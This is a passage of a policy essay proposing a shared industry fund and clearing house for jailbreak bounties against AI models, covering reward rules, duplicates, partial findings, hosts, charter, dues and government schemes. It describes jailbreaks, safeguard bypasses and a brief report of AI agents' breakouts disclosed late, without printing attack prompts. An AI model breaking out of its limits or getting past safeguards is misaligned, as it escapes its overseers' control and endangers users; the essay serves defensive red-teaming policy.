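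AI developers have large paid staffs, so they should handle reports better than volunteers do. But a pool could still overwhelm a small developer, or its testers could find jailbreaks faster than anyone can train a model to resist them. In that case the fund should spend less on new findings and more on fixes. Some likely members have already made a similar choice. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division put $12.5 million into AI tools that help open-source maintainers sort reports, according to Clubic.

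The 80/20 split would also need to change. OpenAI would fix its own model without a $4,000 share of a reward, so that money would do more good if it went to whoever contributes a filter or training data that other members can use.

The Internet Bug Bounty's rules are poorly suited to jailbreaks, because testers would wait a long time for payment and would get nothing if the developer never fixed the flaw. The pool should pay testers once its analysts have confirmed a finding, however long the fix takes.

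The pause also hurt projects that had no say in it. Node.js, a popular system for running web software, had offered rewards through the programme since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that its bounty had to stop when the shared fund did. A pool could protect its members by keeping several months of rewards in reserve and giving notice before it changes the amounts. When GitHub (2026) restructured its bounty in July, it applied the old rules to every report it had already received. That seems a sensible minimum, because a tester may have worked for weeks expecting the published reward.

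### What should count as new?

Most bounty programs don't pay for a flaw that the company already knows about. A shared fund should pay if at least one affected developer didn't know about the flaw and hadn't fixed it.

Developers could abuse this rule by falsely claiming they already knew about a finding. To prevent this, each developer could regularly give the clearing house a hash, the short code described earlier, of its file of internal findings. If it later claimed that it already knew about a tester's jailbreak, it would have to show the analysts the original file. The analysts could check that the file matched the hash and decide whether it described the same attack. A developer without such a record would have to accept the finding as new.

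Attacks that anyone can find on a public forum are harder to price. If the fund pays nothing for them, a developer may never hear that an old trick works on its latest model. If it pays the full reward, testers will spend their time copying posts. At $20,000 each, a hundred of the cheap jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Gemini and Grok would cost the fund $2 million. The clearing house should run the known tricks itself whenever a member releases a model, and pay full rewards only for attacks that its own tools missed.

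### Who gets paid for a duplicate?

Usually, the first person to report a flaw gets the whole reward. This rule is simple and encourages people to report quickly. But a tester who thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of being beaten to a $20,000 reward values it at only $14,000. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow fixes make this worse, because others can keep finding the flaw until the company removes it.

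Duplicates are also becoming more common. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. One likely reason is that many testers now use similar AI models, which find similar bugs. Sprague says that adding more models doesn't necessarily bring the variety that different people do.

The pool could pay 75 per cent of the reward to the first reporter and divide the rest equally among others who found the same flaw independently before the notice went out. If nobody else did, the first reporter would get the full amount. Because the total stays the same, a tester can't make the fund pay more by asking a friend to submit a copy. But the copy could take money from a genuine second finder. With a $20,000 reward, that person would get $5,000, or only $2,500 if the friend also claimed a share. Checking identities and asking each claimant for dated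 notes of the work would help prevent this.

### Should the fund pay for methods or instances?

One jailbreak template may work on 200 different harmful requests. A fund that paid for each request would pay 200 times for a single idea, so it should pay once for the method.

Testers and developers will still argue about what counts as one method. A practical rule is to treat a second report as a duplicate if the fix for the first also stops it. Otherwise, the developer still has a problem and the second report has value. This rule also encourages members to patch broadly, since they pay more if they patch narrowly.

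But it also gives testers a reason to hold findings back. Suppose a tester knows three variants of a method and expects each fix to stop only one. She could submit them months apart and collect $20,000 each time. If the fund instead paid half as much for each variant as for the one before, she would collect $35,000 in total. The fund could offer the same $35,000 for all three submitted together. She would then get her money sooner, with no risk that someone else reports the other variants first, and the developer could fix all three at once.

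### Unreliable and partial findings

OpenAI's rule that an agent hijack should normally work at least half the time leaves a steep drop at 50 per cent. A better rule would pay according to how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. If an attack works with probability *s* on each try, and an attacker can make about 20 independent tries before the developer bans the account, the chance of at least one success is

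1 − (1 − *s*)²⁰.

| Success rate per try | Chance of success in 20 tries | Share of a $20,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | $20,000 |
| 20% | 99% | $19,800 |
| 5% | 64% | $12,800 |
| 1% | 18% | $3,600 |

The pool would need to choose the number of tries for each kind of attack. A criminal who emails hidden instructions to thousands of people gets thousands of tries, so the pool should pay nearly the full amount even for the 1 per cent attack. Very unreliable attacks also cost more to check. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of failing every one of the clearing house's first 60 attempts, so the tester should provide logs that justify running more.

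Some findings are incomplete. A tester might get past the filter that checks her question but not the one that checks the model's answer. If partial findings earn nothing, she has a strong reason to withhold hers until she can complete it, even though another tester may already have the missing half. But paying well for every partial finding will bring the clearing house a great many of them.

The fund could handle this fairly well by making a small payment now and a larger one later. It might pay $1,000 for a confirmed way past one safeguard, then give the finder a quarter of the full reward if someone uses it in a complete jailbreak within six months. The analysts would have to decide whether the jailbreak used the earlier finding. A quarter seems large enough to get testers to submit partial attacks, but small enough that they would still have a reason to finish them.

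### Pricing a finding that affects three developers

Suppose that the pool has five members, A to E, and a new jailbreak works on the models of A, B and D. If each paid its own bounty of $20,000, the finding would cost them $60,000 altogether. A pool could instead pay $20,000 for the finding plus half as much for each further developer affected. With *n* affected developers, the reward is

$20,000 + $10,000 × (*n* − 1).

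For three developers this comes to $40,000, or $13,333 for each affected firm.

| Developers affected | Separate bounties | Pooled reward | Cost per affected firm | Cost per member if all five share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $13,333 | $8,000 |
| 4 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 |
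| 5 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The pool would pay the tester $20,000 less than three separate bounties, but she would rarely collect all three today. She would have to join three programmes, and the confidentiality agreement in one might stop her from reporting the finding to the other two. If only A paid her, the pool would double her income from the finding. She would also avoid checking and reporting it three times, which partly justifies paying her less for the second and third developers.

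The extra $10,000 gives testers a reason to look for attacks that work on many models. It also gives them more reason to target the best-defended models, since attacks that succeed there transfer to most others. A jailbreak that works on all five models earns $60,000, while one that works only on the weakest earns at most $20,000.

### The trap in charging only the affected firms

The pool still has to decide who pays the $40,000. It seems fair to charge A, B and D, since they benefit from the report. *Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021), a proposal for software, describes one model in which each vendor buys the vulnerabilities in its own products and another in which the programme buys all of them.

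Charging the affected firms gives each of them a reason to deny that it is affected. Suppose D says the jailbreak doesn't work on its model, and the pool believes it. The reward falls to $30,000. D saves $13,333, the tester loses $10,000, and A and B each pay an extra $1,667. D may also feel free to leave the flaw unfixed, since the pool considers its model unaffected. A and B have the same motive to deny the flaw, so the firms could end up arguing over who should pay while the jailbreak still works on all three models.

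Flat dues largely remove this motive. If all five members share each reward equally, denying the flaw lowers D's bill only from $8,000 to $6,000. If members pay fixed dues at the start of the year, D saves nothing that year. D might still deny the flaw to avoid a repair deadline or a bad public record, so the clearing house should use its own tests to decide who is affected.

Under flat dues, however, C and E pay for a flaw they don't have, and a developer with poor safeguards has less financial reason to improve them. A charge for missing the repair deadline would restore some of that incentive. Unlike a charge for being affected, it would apply only to a developer that had been told about the flaw and had not fixed it in time.

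### Paying people who may find nothing

A bounty pays only for success, which works badly when success is rare. Suppose a month of a skilled tester's time is worth $10,000 and she has a 10 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak on a well-defended model in that month. A $50,000 bounty is then worth $5,000 to her on average, and she would do better to take other work. The bounty would have to be $100,000 to cover her time, or $500,000 if the developer improved its safeguards and her chance fell to 2 per cent.

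The fund could instead pay her $6,000 a month as a retainer, a regular fee for being available, plus $40,000 for each finding. With a 10 per cent chance of success each month, she would again average $10,000 a month, but she could pay her rent in the months when she found nothing. Sridhar and Ng report that Google has combined retainers with bonuses to attract established testers, and that one leading HackerOne tester liked the arrangement. They worry that such deals could draw the best testers away from companies with less money, but a shared fund would give those companies access to the same testers.

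Hourly pay is better for routine work, such as checking whether a fix holds or trying an old attack on a new model. It requires more supervision, because someone paid by the hour has no financial reason to hurry or to try anything difficult.

A fund can also pay for a careful search that finds nothing. A developer learns very little from the fact that nobody has reported a jailbreak, since perhaps nobody looked. Suppose it believes there is a 30 per cent chance that its new filter has a serious hole. If a tester who would find such a hole 80 per cent of the time reports that she found none, the chance falls to

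(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9 per cent.

If she was careless and would have found a hole only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that the model has one falls only to about 26 per cent. Unlike a careful search, a careless one is mostly not worth paying for, but the two reports may look the same. The clearing house could tell them apart by sometimes giving testers a model with a hole that the developer had planted. A tester who kept missing such holes would stop getting this kind of work. Testers should also agree in advance which methods they will try, so that the fund knows what it is paying for.

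Another option is a reward that starts low and rises steadily until somebody claims it. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction of this sort, proposed by Andy Ozment. Everyone could judge from the size of the reward how hard a model was to break. But a rising reward tempts testers to wait. Suppose the reward is $20,000 and goes up by $5,000 a month. A tester who already has a jailbreak gains by waiting a month unless the chance that someone else reports it first is at least 20 per cent. During that month, criminals may find it too. If the reward goes up by only $500 a month, a chance of about 2.4 per cent is enough to remove the gain from waiting, so a pool should raise the reward slowly if it uses this method at all.

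A fund could use several of these methods because they suit different jobs. Bounties let unknown testers take part, retainers keep proven testers working on hard targets, and hourly pay covers routine checks.

### Sale to criminals

A tester who finds a dangerous jailbreak can also sell it to someone who wants to use it. Sridhar and Ng found indirect evidence that this affects software bounties. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside finance, retail, medicine and government. The median programme received four. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that people sell flaws where stolen data is easy to turn into money, as it is at banks. But banks also spend heavily on security, so testers may find fewer flaws there.

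A pool probably can't outbid every criminal or foreign intelligence service, but it may not need to. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarises work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone doesn't control the market for secret flaws. Selling to criminals is risky, and the buyer may not pay. Maillart and colleagues recommend making legitimate transactions smoother and more certain, to reduce the temptation to sell elsewhere. Paying within days of confirming a finding would help more than promising a larger sum after a 90-day embargo.

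A dishonest tester could still report a jailbreak and sell a copy of it. The copy loses its value once developers fix the flaw, so fast fixes are the best defence. The fund could also hold back a fifth of a large reward until the flaw is fixed, and refuse to pay that part if developers found from their logs that she had passed the jailbreak to others. This would delay part of an honest tester's reward, so the fund should release the remainder after a fixed period even if the developer hasn't fixed the flaw.

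### Do rewards train attackers?

A large reward also encourages people to learn how to break safeguards. Most of them will never win anything, and some could later use what they learned to do harm. Google's experience is mildly reassuring, because its higher top rewards attracted a few very good newcomers rather than a large number of people. Many working tricks are already online, so a bounty adds little to what a determined beginner can learn.

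The risk is greater when the work exposes testers to rare knowledge. A tester who spends months on a biology programme may learn which questions experts consider dangerous and which answers are correct. The fund should give those questions and answers only to people who need them, and let other testers show that their methods work on harmless substitutes.

Attackers as well as defenders learn from published reports. From 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish new reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after it fixes the flaw, partly to help other testers learn. This works for bugs that Google can remove completely. But a detailed jailbreak report could help attackers break other models for years, so a pool should teach its registered testers privately instead.

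Rewards can also corrupt developers' own staff. An engineer who knows about an unfixed weakness could tip off a friend and split the $20,000 reward. Members should bar their staff and those employees' close relatives from claiming rewards, and the clearing house should investigate any tester who repeatedly reports flaws days after one developer finds them internally.

### Distress, taxes and sanctions

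Some testers spend their days trying to make models produce descriptions of torture, abuse or suicide, and reading the results. A fund that pays more for more extreme output gives them a reason to continue after they have proved the flaw. The fund should instead pay for the method and tell testers to stop once they have enough evidence. Freelance testers who find the work distressing have no employer to ask for help, so the fund could pay for counselling and let people on retainers switch to milder subjects without losing money. Its own analysts would need the same support, since they would see the worst material from every tester.

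Paying people in many countries also takes a lot of administration. Google paid 632 testers from 68 countries in 2023, according to Wang and colleagues. Rewards are usually taxable income, and a single payer could save testers from filling in separate forms for five developers. The payer must also check that it isn't sending money to someone under sanctions, which makes it hard to pay a tester who wants to stay anonymous. The staff member who checks her identity could also pay her, so that the analysts never learn her name.

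Sanctions may forbid the fund from paying a tester who has found a serious flaw, for example because she lives in a sanctioned country. The pool should tell testers about this restriction before they submit anything, and take legal advice on whether it can still accept their reports without payment. Developers need to know about a jailbreak even if they can't pay the person who found it, because it works just as well as any other.

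## Who should run the pool, and who should pay for it?

Whoever runs the pool has to hold the reward money, store working attacks securely and tell rival companies what to fix. An industry body, an independent non-profit or university centre, a government institute or a commercial bounty platform could do this. Each already does part of the work, but none is trusted by everyone a pool would depend on.

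### An industry body

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could start a pool soonest. Its six members have already signed a sharing agreement, and it has a secure channel, legal arrangements and a scale for rating jailbreaks. Developers are comfortable giving it information because they control the forum.

That control is also the problem, because the FMF's staff would have to tell the member companies that fund it that a flaw was serious or that a deadline had passed. A tester who disputed a company's reward would be appealing to an association that the company belongs to. Developers' recent record on disclosure isn't reassuring either. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other firms often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

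A second industry body may soon exist. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the companies are considering whether SAFA should test models itself. Doing so would give it some of the skills a clearing house needs.

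*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' model for the authority (SAFA) is FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA's power comes largely from the law. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. A developer, however, could leave SAFA if it disliked a decision. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

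A much broader group has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would cover security incidents involving AI agents. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), more than 120 organisations belong to the coalition behind SAFE, and participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names five contributors (NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat), none of which belongs to the FMF.

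SAFE would collect accounts of what went wrong, whereas the pool would mostly collect attacks that testers had found before anyone was hurt. Still, SAFE's draft principle that no single vendor can control the group's findings would suit any industry host (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

### A non-profit or university centre

CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon has relayed reports of security flaws between competing companies since 1988. It sells no AI models, testers in conventional software security know it, and it already receives reports from FLARE-AI. Its staff's job includes checking whether other vendors share a reported flaw. CERT/CC's Lauren McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that the person who reports a flaw usually isn't checking for this.

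They have less experience with jailbreaks, and they are not fully independent. CERT/CC is part of a research centre that the US Defense Department sponsors, and another federal agency, CISA, funds its reporting service. A Chinese developer, and perhaps a European one, might hesitate to send CERT/CC a working attack.

Government money can also stop suddenly. In April 2025 the federal contract for the programme that issues CVE numbers came within about a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.

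A new non-profit could run the pool as a clearing house and hire from groups that break models professionally. One such group, FAR.AI, has discovered universal jailbreaks in models from all the leading developers, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release and for governments after release, and an organisation that works for a developer shouldn't also decide how serious that developer's flaws are. The new non-profit could avoid this conflict by refusing testing contracts, though it would start with no reputation and no income.

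### A government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading models. Taxpayers fund them, so no developer can threaten their budgets directly. They can also consult people with classified knowledge of weapons, who may be the only ones who can tell whether a model's answer would work.

Developers have good reason to worry about a government hosting the pool. If a company expects a warning to lead to an order like the one against Claude Fable 5, it will want to dispute the warning first.

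Testers may be nervous too, particularly those who live abroad or whose work breaks a developer's usage policy. Kennedy and colleagues argue that red teaming serves the public interest better when public bodies are involved, but they don't name the US government partner in their exercise at the CAMLIS conference. Testers in a permanent pool would want to know which agency was reading their work.

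ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine the most advanced models. Companies that want their own standards body would benefit if others shared that view, though it could still be right.

A public host doesn't guarantee legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced the council where it met infrastructure companies. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the old council gave participants liability protections, which the filing for the new one omits. Executives had relied on those protections to talk frankly about their companies' weaknesses.

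Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for a different public host, an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres usually bring together analysts from several agencies. Such a centre might be good at spotting who was exploiting a jailbreak, but would probably put off testers who wanted to stay anonymous.

### A commercial bounty platform

HackerOne and Bugcrowd already have accounts for many thousands of testers, and they know how to sort reports and pay people abroad. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* argues that the bottleneck is now checking flaws, ranking them and getting them fixed, rather than finding them. HackerOne sells help with much of that work, but the flood of valid reports that stopped its own Internet Bug Bounty supports the claim.

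A bounty platform's customers are the companies whose flaws it handles. If it announced that OpenAI had ignored a serious finding, it might lose OpenAI's ordinary bounty business, which could be worth more to it than the pool. It would also still be running private programmes whose confidentiality agreements the pool is meant to loosen.

### Comparing the hosts

| | Industry body | Non-profit or university centre | Government institute | Bounty platform |
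|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust from developers | High among members | Good for CERT/CC, unproven for a newcomer | Mixed, because it may lead to orders | Good |
| Trust from testers | Low | Probably highest | Varies by country | Moderate |
| Technical skill | High, if members lend staff | High in coordination, but may need jailbreak experts | High in Britain, disputed in the US | High in sorting and payment, lower on weapons |
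| Legal protection | Contracts, plus US law for some findings | The same | Potentially strongest, but not guaranteed | Contracts, plus US law for some findings |
| Independence from those who pay | Low | Depends on its funding | Independent of developers, but not of politicians | Low |

An independent non-profit is probably the best choice to run the pool. It would rate findings, set deadlines and decide what to publish, and pay others for the remaining work. A bounty platform could handle testers' accounts and payments without seeing the attacks. Government specialists could check the few outputs that can't be assessed without secret knowledge, and the FMF could bring in its members under an agreement they have already signed.

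This arrangement would take longer to set up than an expanded FMF. A pool run by the FMF starting next month would be better than one run by a perfect non-profit in three years, provided that outsiders took over the ratings and the published statistics within a fixed time.

### Why members of earlier schemes contributed or only listened

American industries have shared warnings about computer attacks since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks set up one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Its members pay dues that rise with their size, can submit information anonymously, and can specify how widely others may share it. Banks face many of the same criminals, so a bank that sends a warning may well need one from another bank soon.

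Large ISACs have thousands of members, many of which mostly read what others report. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a small bank with two security staff can block an attack that a larger bank has described, even if it rarely discovers a new one itself. A jailbreak pool should likewise expect its smallest members to use more findings than they contribute, and put the duty to contribute mainly on those that do a lot of testing.

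The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing scheme is a less encouraging example. It began in 2016 as a free service that lets companies and agencies automatically exchange signs of an attack, such as a suspicious internet address. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives legal protection to companies that use it. The scheme therefore offered low cost, speed and legal protection, the three things companies most often ask for.

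The exchange still shrank. The Homeland Security inspector general reported in 2024 that it had gone from roughly 300 participants in 2020 to fewer than 150 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent. The inspector general blamed the lack of a plan to recruit and keep contributors. One major contributor had also stopped sharing over security concerns. An exchange that relies on a few large sources can collapse when one leaves, and the FMF's exchange is even more exposed to this because it has only six members.

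In an earlier report, from 2022, the same office found that most of the indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A company can't tell from a bare internet address who is attacking, how, or whether to worry. Contributors probably saw little result from their effort, and recipients had little reason to start contributing. A clearing house that reproduces each jailbreak and tells each developer how often it works on their models would avoid much of this problem, at a far higher cost per report.

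Lantern, a scheme against online child sexual abuse, gives contributors more visible results. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in November 2023. A company that catches an abuser shares signals, such as an email address or username. The other companies check their own services for these signals and decide what to do under their own rules. In a pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses with Meta, which then removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles and pages and Instagram accounts.

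Abusers often approach a child on one service and then move to another, so each company holds part of the evidence. No company gains customers when a rival fails to catch them. Developers have less reason to share jailbreaks, because those with the best safeguards get little back from the rest and may gain customers when a rival's safeguards fail. But a red-teaming pool could copy the feedback that companies get when they share evidence of child abuse. If Anthropic sent in an attack and heard two weeks later that three other companies had blocked it, its staff would find it easier to justify sending the next one.

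Lantern also shares information about people, so a mistaken signal about an innocent user could spread from one service to another. A jailbreak pool can mostly avoid this because it shares techniques. Its charter should forbid members from using it to exchange lists of suspicious accounts, because testers who feared being banned from five services at once would not take part.

### What the charter should settle

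The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates can leave members with too much low-value information while important warnings fail to reach the people who need them. A pool's charter therefore has to settle some awkward questions before anyone reports a serious finding.

Deciding which developers to admit is the hardest question, because those with the weakest safeguards have the most to gain but may be the least able to protect the findings they receive. A reasonable minimum for members would be an engineer on call, secure storage, test accounts for the clearing house, and a promise to use findings only for defence. The pool could lend secure equipment to small companies that met the other conditions. SAFE's draft processes apply equally to open and proprietary systems. The pool should likewise admit open-weight developers on the same terms, with most of their testing done before release.

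Foreign developers raise a different problem. Suppose an attack works on both DeepSeek's model and Claude. Sending it to DeepSeek would give a Chinese company a working attack on an American model, but withholding it would leave DeepSeek's users exposed, including many outside China. Any member could misuse an attack, but export controls and political pressure make it harder for an American host to take that risk with a Chinese company.

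One compromise is to send companies outside the pool a general description of an attack immediately and the full details once members have blocked it. This breaks the rule that every affected developer should hear at the same time, and it leaves some users unprotected for longer. It is still better than telling outside companies nothing, because a developer should never have to pay dues to learn that its own model is unsafe.

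Members will also disagree about what they must contribute. The charter could require each member to report any finding within seven days if it is above a set severity and might affect others, whether it came from staff or a contractor. A senior executive could sign a yearly statement that the company had complied, and an auditor could check a sample of its internal records. A company could still hide a finding by never writing it down, but then its engineers would struggle to fix it.

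If votes were weighted by revenue, the two or three largest companies could outvote all the others. If each company had one vote, small members could impose costs on larger ones while paying little themselves. It would be safer to let members vote on the budget but not on individual cases. A nine-person board might have three people from developers, two testers, two outside specialists, one representative of businesses that use the models, and an independent chair. Developers would have a say, but they couldn't block a rating by voting together.

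Deadlines should depend on severity, and the staff handling a case should decide whether to extend them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that SAFE's draft includes a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. This limit helps when customers can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting an agent from their email. For most jailbreaks, only the developer can act, so its deadline for a first block matters more.

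As things stand, a developer that ignores a finding risks little. The FMF's agreement is voluntary, and its public descriptions mention no penalty. Since a pool can't threaten to publish a working jailbreak, it could use a series of milder penalties:

1. When a deadline passes, the clearing house writes to the company's chief executive.
2. After another week, the company pays a weekly charge into the reward fund.
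3. After 30 days, the clearing house publishes the company's name, the severity of the flaw and the length of the delay, but not the method.
4. A company that does this repeatedly loses its vote and its access to subsidised testing.

The pool should keep sending warnings even to a member at the last stage. Cutting it off would harm the people who use its models and make the next attack more likely to succeed. A charge of $50,000 a week would be too small to put pressure on a large developer, so the pool would have to rely mainly on publicity. Customers could help by writing the pool's deadlines into their contracts. A bank or government department that threatened to cancel its contract would have more influence than the pool.

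The charter also has to specify what governments are told and when. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose telling them as soon as developers hear. That makes sense for the most severe findings, because officials may have to warn hospitals or the police. For most others, a monthly summary would be enough. Even in severe cases, an agency usually needs to know which models are affected and what the attack makes possible, not the full prompt. Because intelligence agencies attack systems as well as defend them, members and testers abroad would reasonably want the charter to name every agency that can see a working attack.

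Published totals would let outsiders judge whether the pool was achieving anything. Time to fix is a fairer measure than the number of jailbreaks found in each model, because a model that attracts 1,000 testers will have more reported flaws than one that attracts ten. The pool should also publish how many findings each member contributed, in broad bands, and how many led to a fix at another company. That last figure is more useful than a long list of members, as the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing shows.

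### A budget for one year

Suppose that the pool handles 50 paid findings a year, with an average reward of $40,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Expense | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 12 staff at $250,000 each, including benefits | $3,000,000 |
| Secure systems and access to models | $1,000,000 |
| Outside experts | $500,000 |
| Lawyers, insurance and audits | $500,000 |
| Rewards for 50 findings | $2,000,000 |
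| Retainers for 10 testers at $6,000 a month | $720,000 |
| Addition to the reserve | $280,000 |
| Total | $8,000,000 |

Each finding costs the pool $160,000 on average, of which the tester receives $40,000. Most of the rest pays for people and systems that the pool needs no matter how few reports arrive. If the pool handled 100 findings with the same staff, the average cost per finding would fall to $100,000.

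Suppose the pool has three large members, each with $30 billion in annual AI revenue, and five small ones, each with $200 million. Each large member handles 30 per cent of the members' total usage, and each small one handles 2 per cent.

| Who pays | Each large member | Each small member |
|---|---|---|
| Flat dues | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Dues by revenue | $2,640,000 | $18,000 |
| Dues by usage | $2,400,000 | $160,000 |
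| $100,000 each, and the rest by revenue | $2,470,000 | $116,000 |
| Grants or donations for half, and the rest by revenue | $1,320,000 | $9,000 |

Flat dues of $1 million would keep most small companies out, because a small developer could hire four security engineers of its own for that money. Dues based on revenue would cost every member less than 0.01% of its AI revenue, so no member could seriously object to the price.

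Revenue is hard to measure, though. Google sells AI inside products that also make money in other ways, and companies don't want rivals to see detailed sales figures. An outside accountant could place each member in a broad revenue band and tell the others only the band. Usage better reflects the risk a developer creates, but charging by it would penalise companies that sell large volumes cheaply. It also wouldn't work for open-weight models, because their developers can't measure how much people use downloaded copies.

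If dues are based on revenue, the three large members provide almost 99 per cent of the money. If one of them left, the pool would lose $2.64 million, nearly as much as it pays testers in a year. A large member could get its way just by hinting that it might leave. The charter should therefore require a departing member to pay another full year's dues.

Capping each company's contribution at a fifth of the budget would help more. Each large member would pay $1.6 million and the small ones would still pay $18,000, leaving a gap of about $3.1 million. Grants and donations would be especially useful for filling it, because they would stop any one developer from being indispensable.

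Neither government nor foundation funding is wholly safe. MS-ISAC, which helps American state and local governments with computer security, had federal support for years and offered free membership, but began charging after that support ended in September 2025. Foundations change their priorities too, and a donor may own shares in an AI developer. The pool should ask for commitments of at least three years, publish every contribution, and apply the one-fifth cap to governments and foundations as well as companies.

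The best scheme seems to be for members to pay a basic fee plus dues based on revenue, up to a cap, with outside money covering any shortfall. The fee gives small members a modest stake, and the pool could waive it for those that can't afford it. Fines for missed deadlines should fund testers' rewards, not staff salaries, so that staff never benefit from finding a member at fault.

### Where governments stand

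The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI security, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the national cyber director's office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, and would probably help AI companies share information about threats, including flaws in their models, and brief the government.

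In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said that agencies were still circulating a draft memo and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described the centre as still under discussion. Andersen said the government wanted to get the centre right so that industry wouldn't feel the need for a parallel group. Within eight months, companies had proposed both SAFE and SAFA. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) had already announced a separate organisation using the AI-ISAC name.

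The government moved much faster on ordinary software flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury to form a clearing house "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry", according to Mayer Brown (2026). In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities.

Gold Eagle handles the many software flaws that AI models now find. It checks reports, removes duplicates and notifies vendors through CERT/CC's online platform, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A jailbreak pool needs several of the same jobs done, but Gold Eagle wasn't built to handle flaws in a model's own safeguards. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) also notes that the launch left unclear how companies would join and how the government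 would protect sensitive findings. Wiley Rein advises companies that aren't sure the 2015 Act covers them to seek protection in the contracts that govern participation, which would be good advice for members of a jailbreak pool too.

According to *Policy Pulse*, the same order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release, and it states that it does not create a compulsory licensing system. Britain's institute also relies on developers' cooperation. Both governments can therefore find jailbreaks in new models, but neither arrangement requires a company to tell its competitors about them.

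That could change in the United States. On 12 November, members of President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA. House Republicans have also introduced a bill to create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board could not regulate, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. A similar protection for the pool's case reports would make developers' lawyers much less worried.

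The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, agree to report serious incidents to the authorities. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, SpaceXAI (then xAI) signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

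These duties start when harm occurs, so they wouldn't normally cover a jailbreak that a tester finds but nobody misuses. The code mentions bug bounties as one way to learn about risks after release, but it doesn't require developers to warn their rivals. European law could still strengthen a pool, because a regulator asking how a developer had managed a known risk could request the pool's record of the finding. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $900 million, a far stronger incentive than a charge of $50,000 a week.
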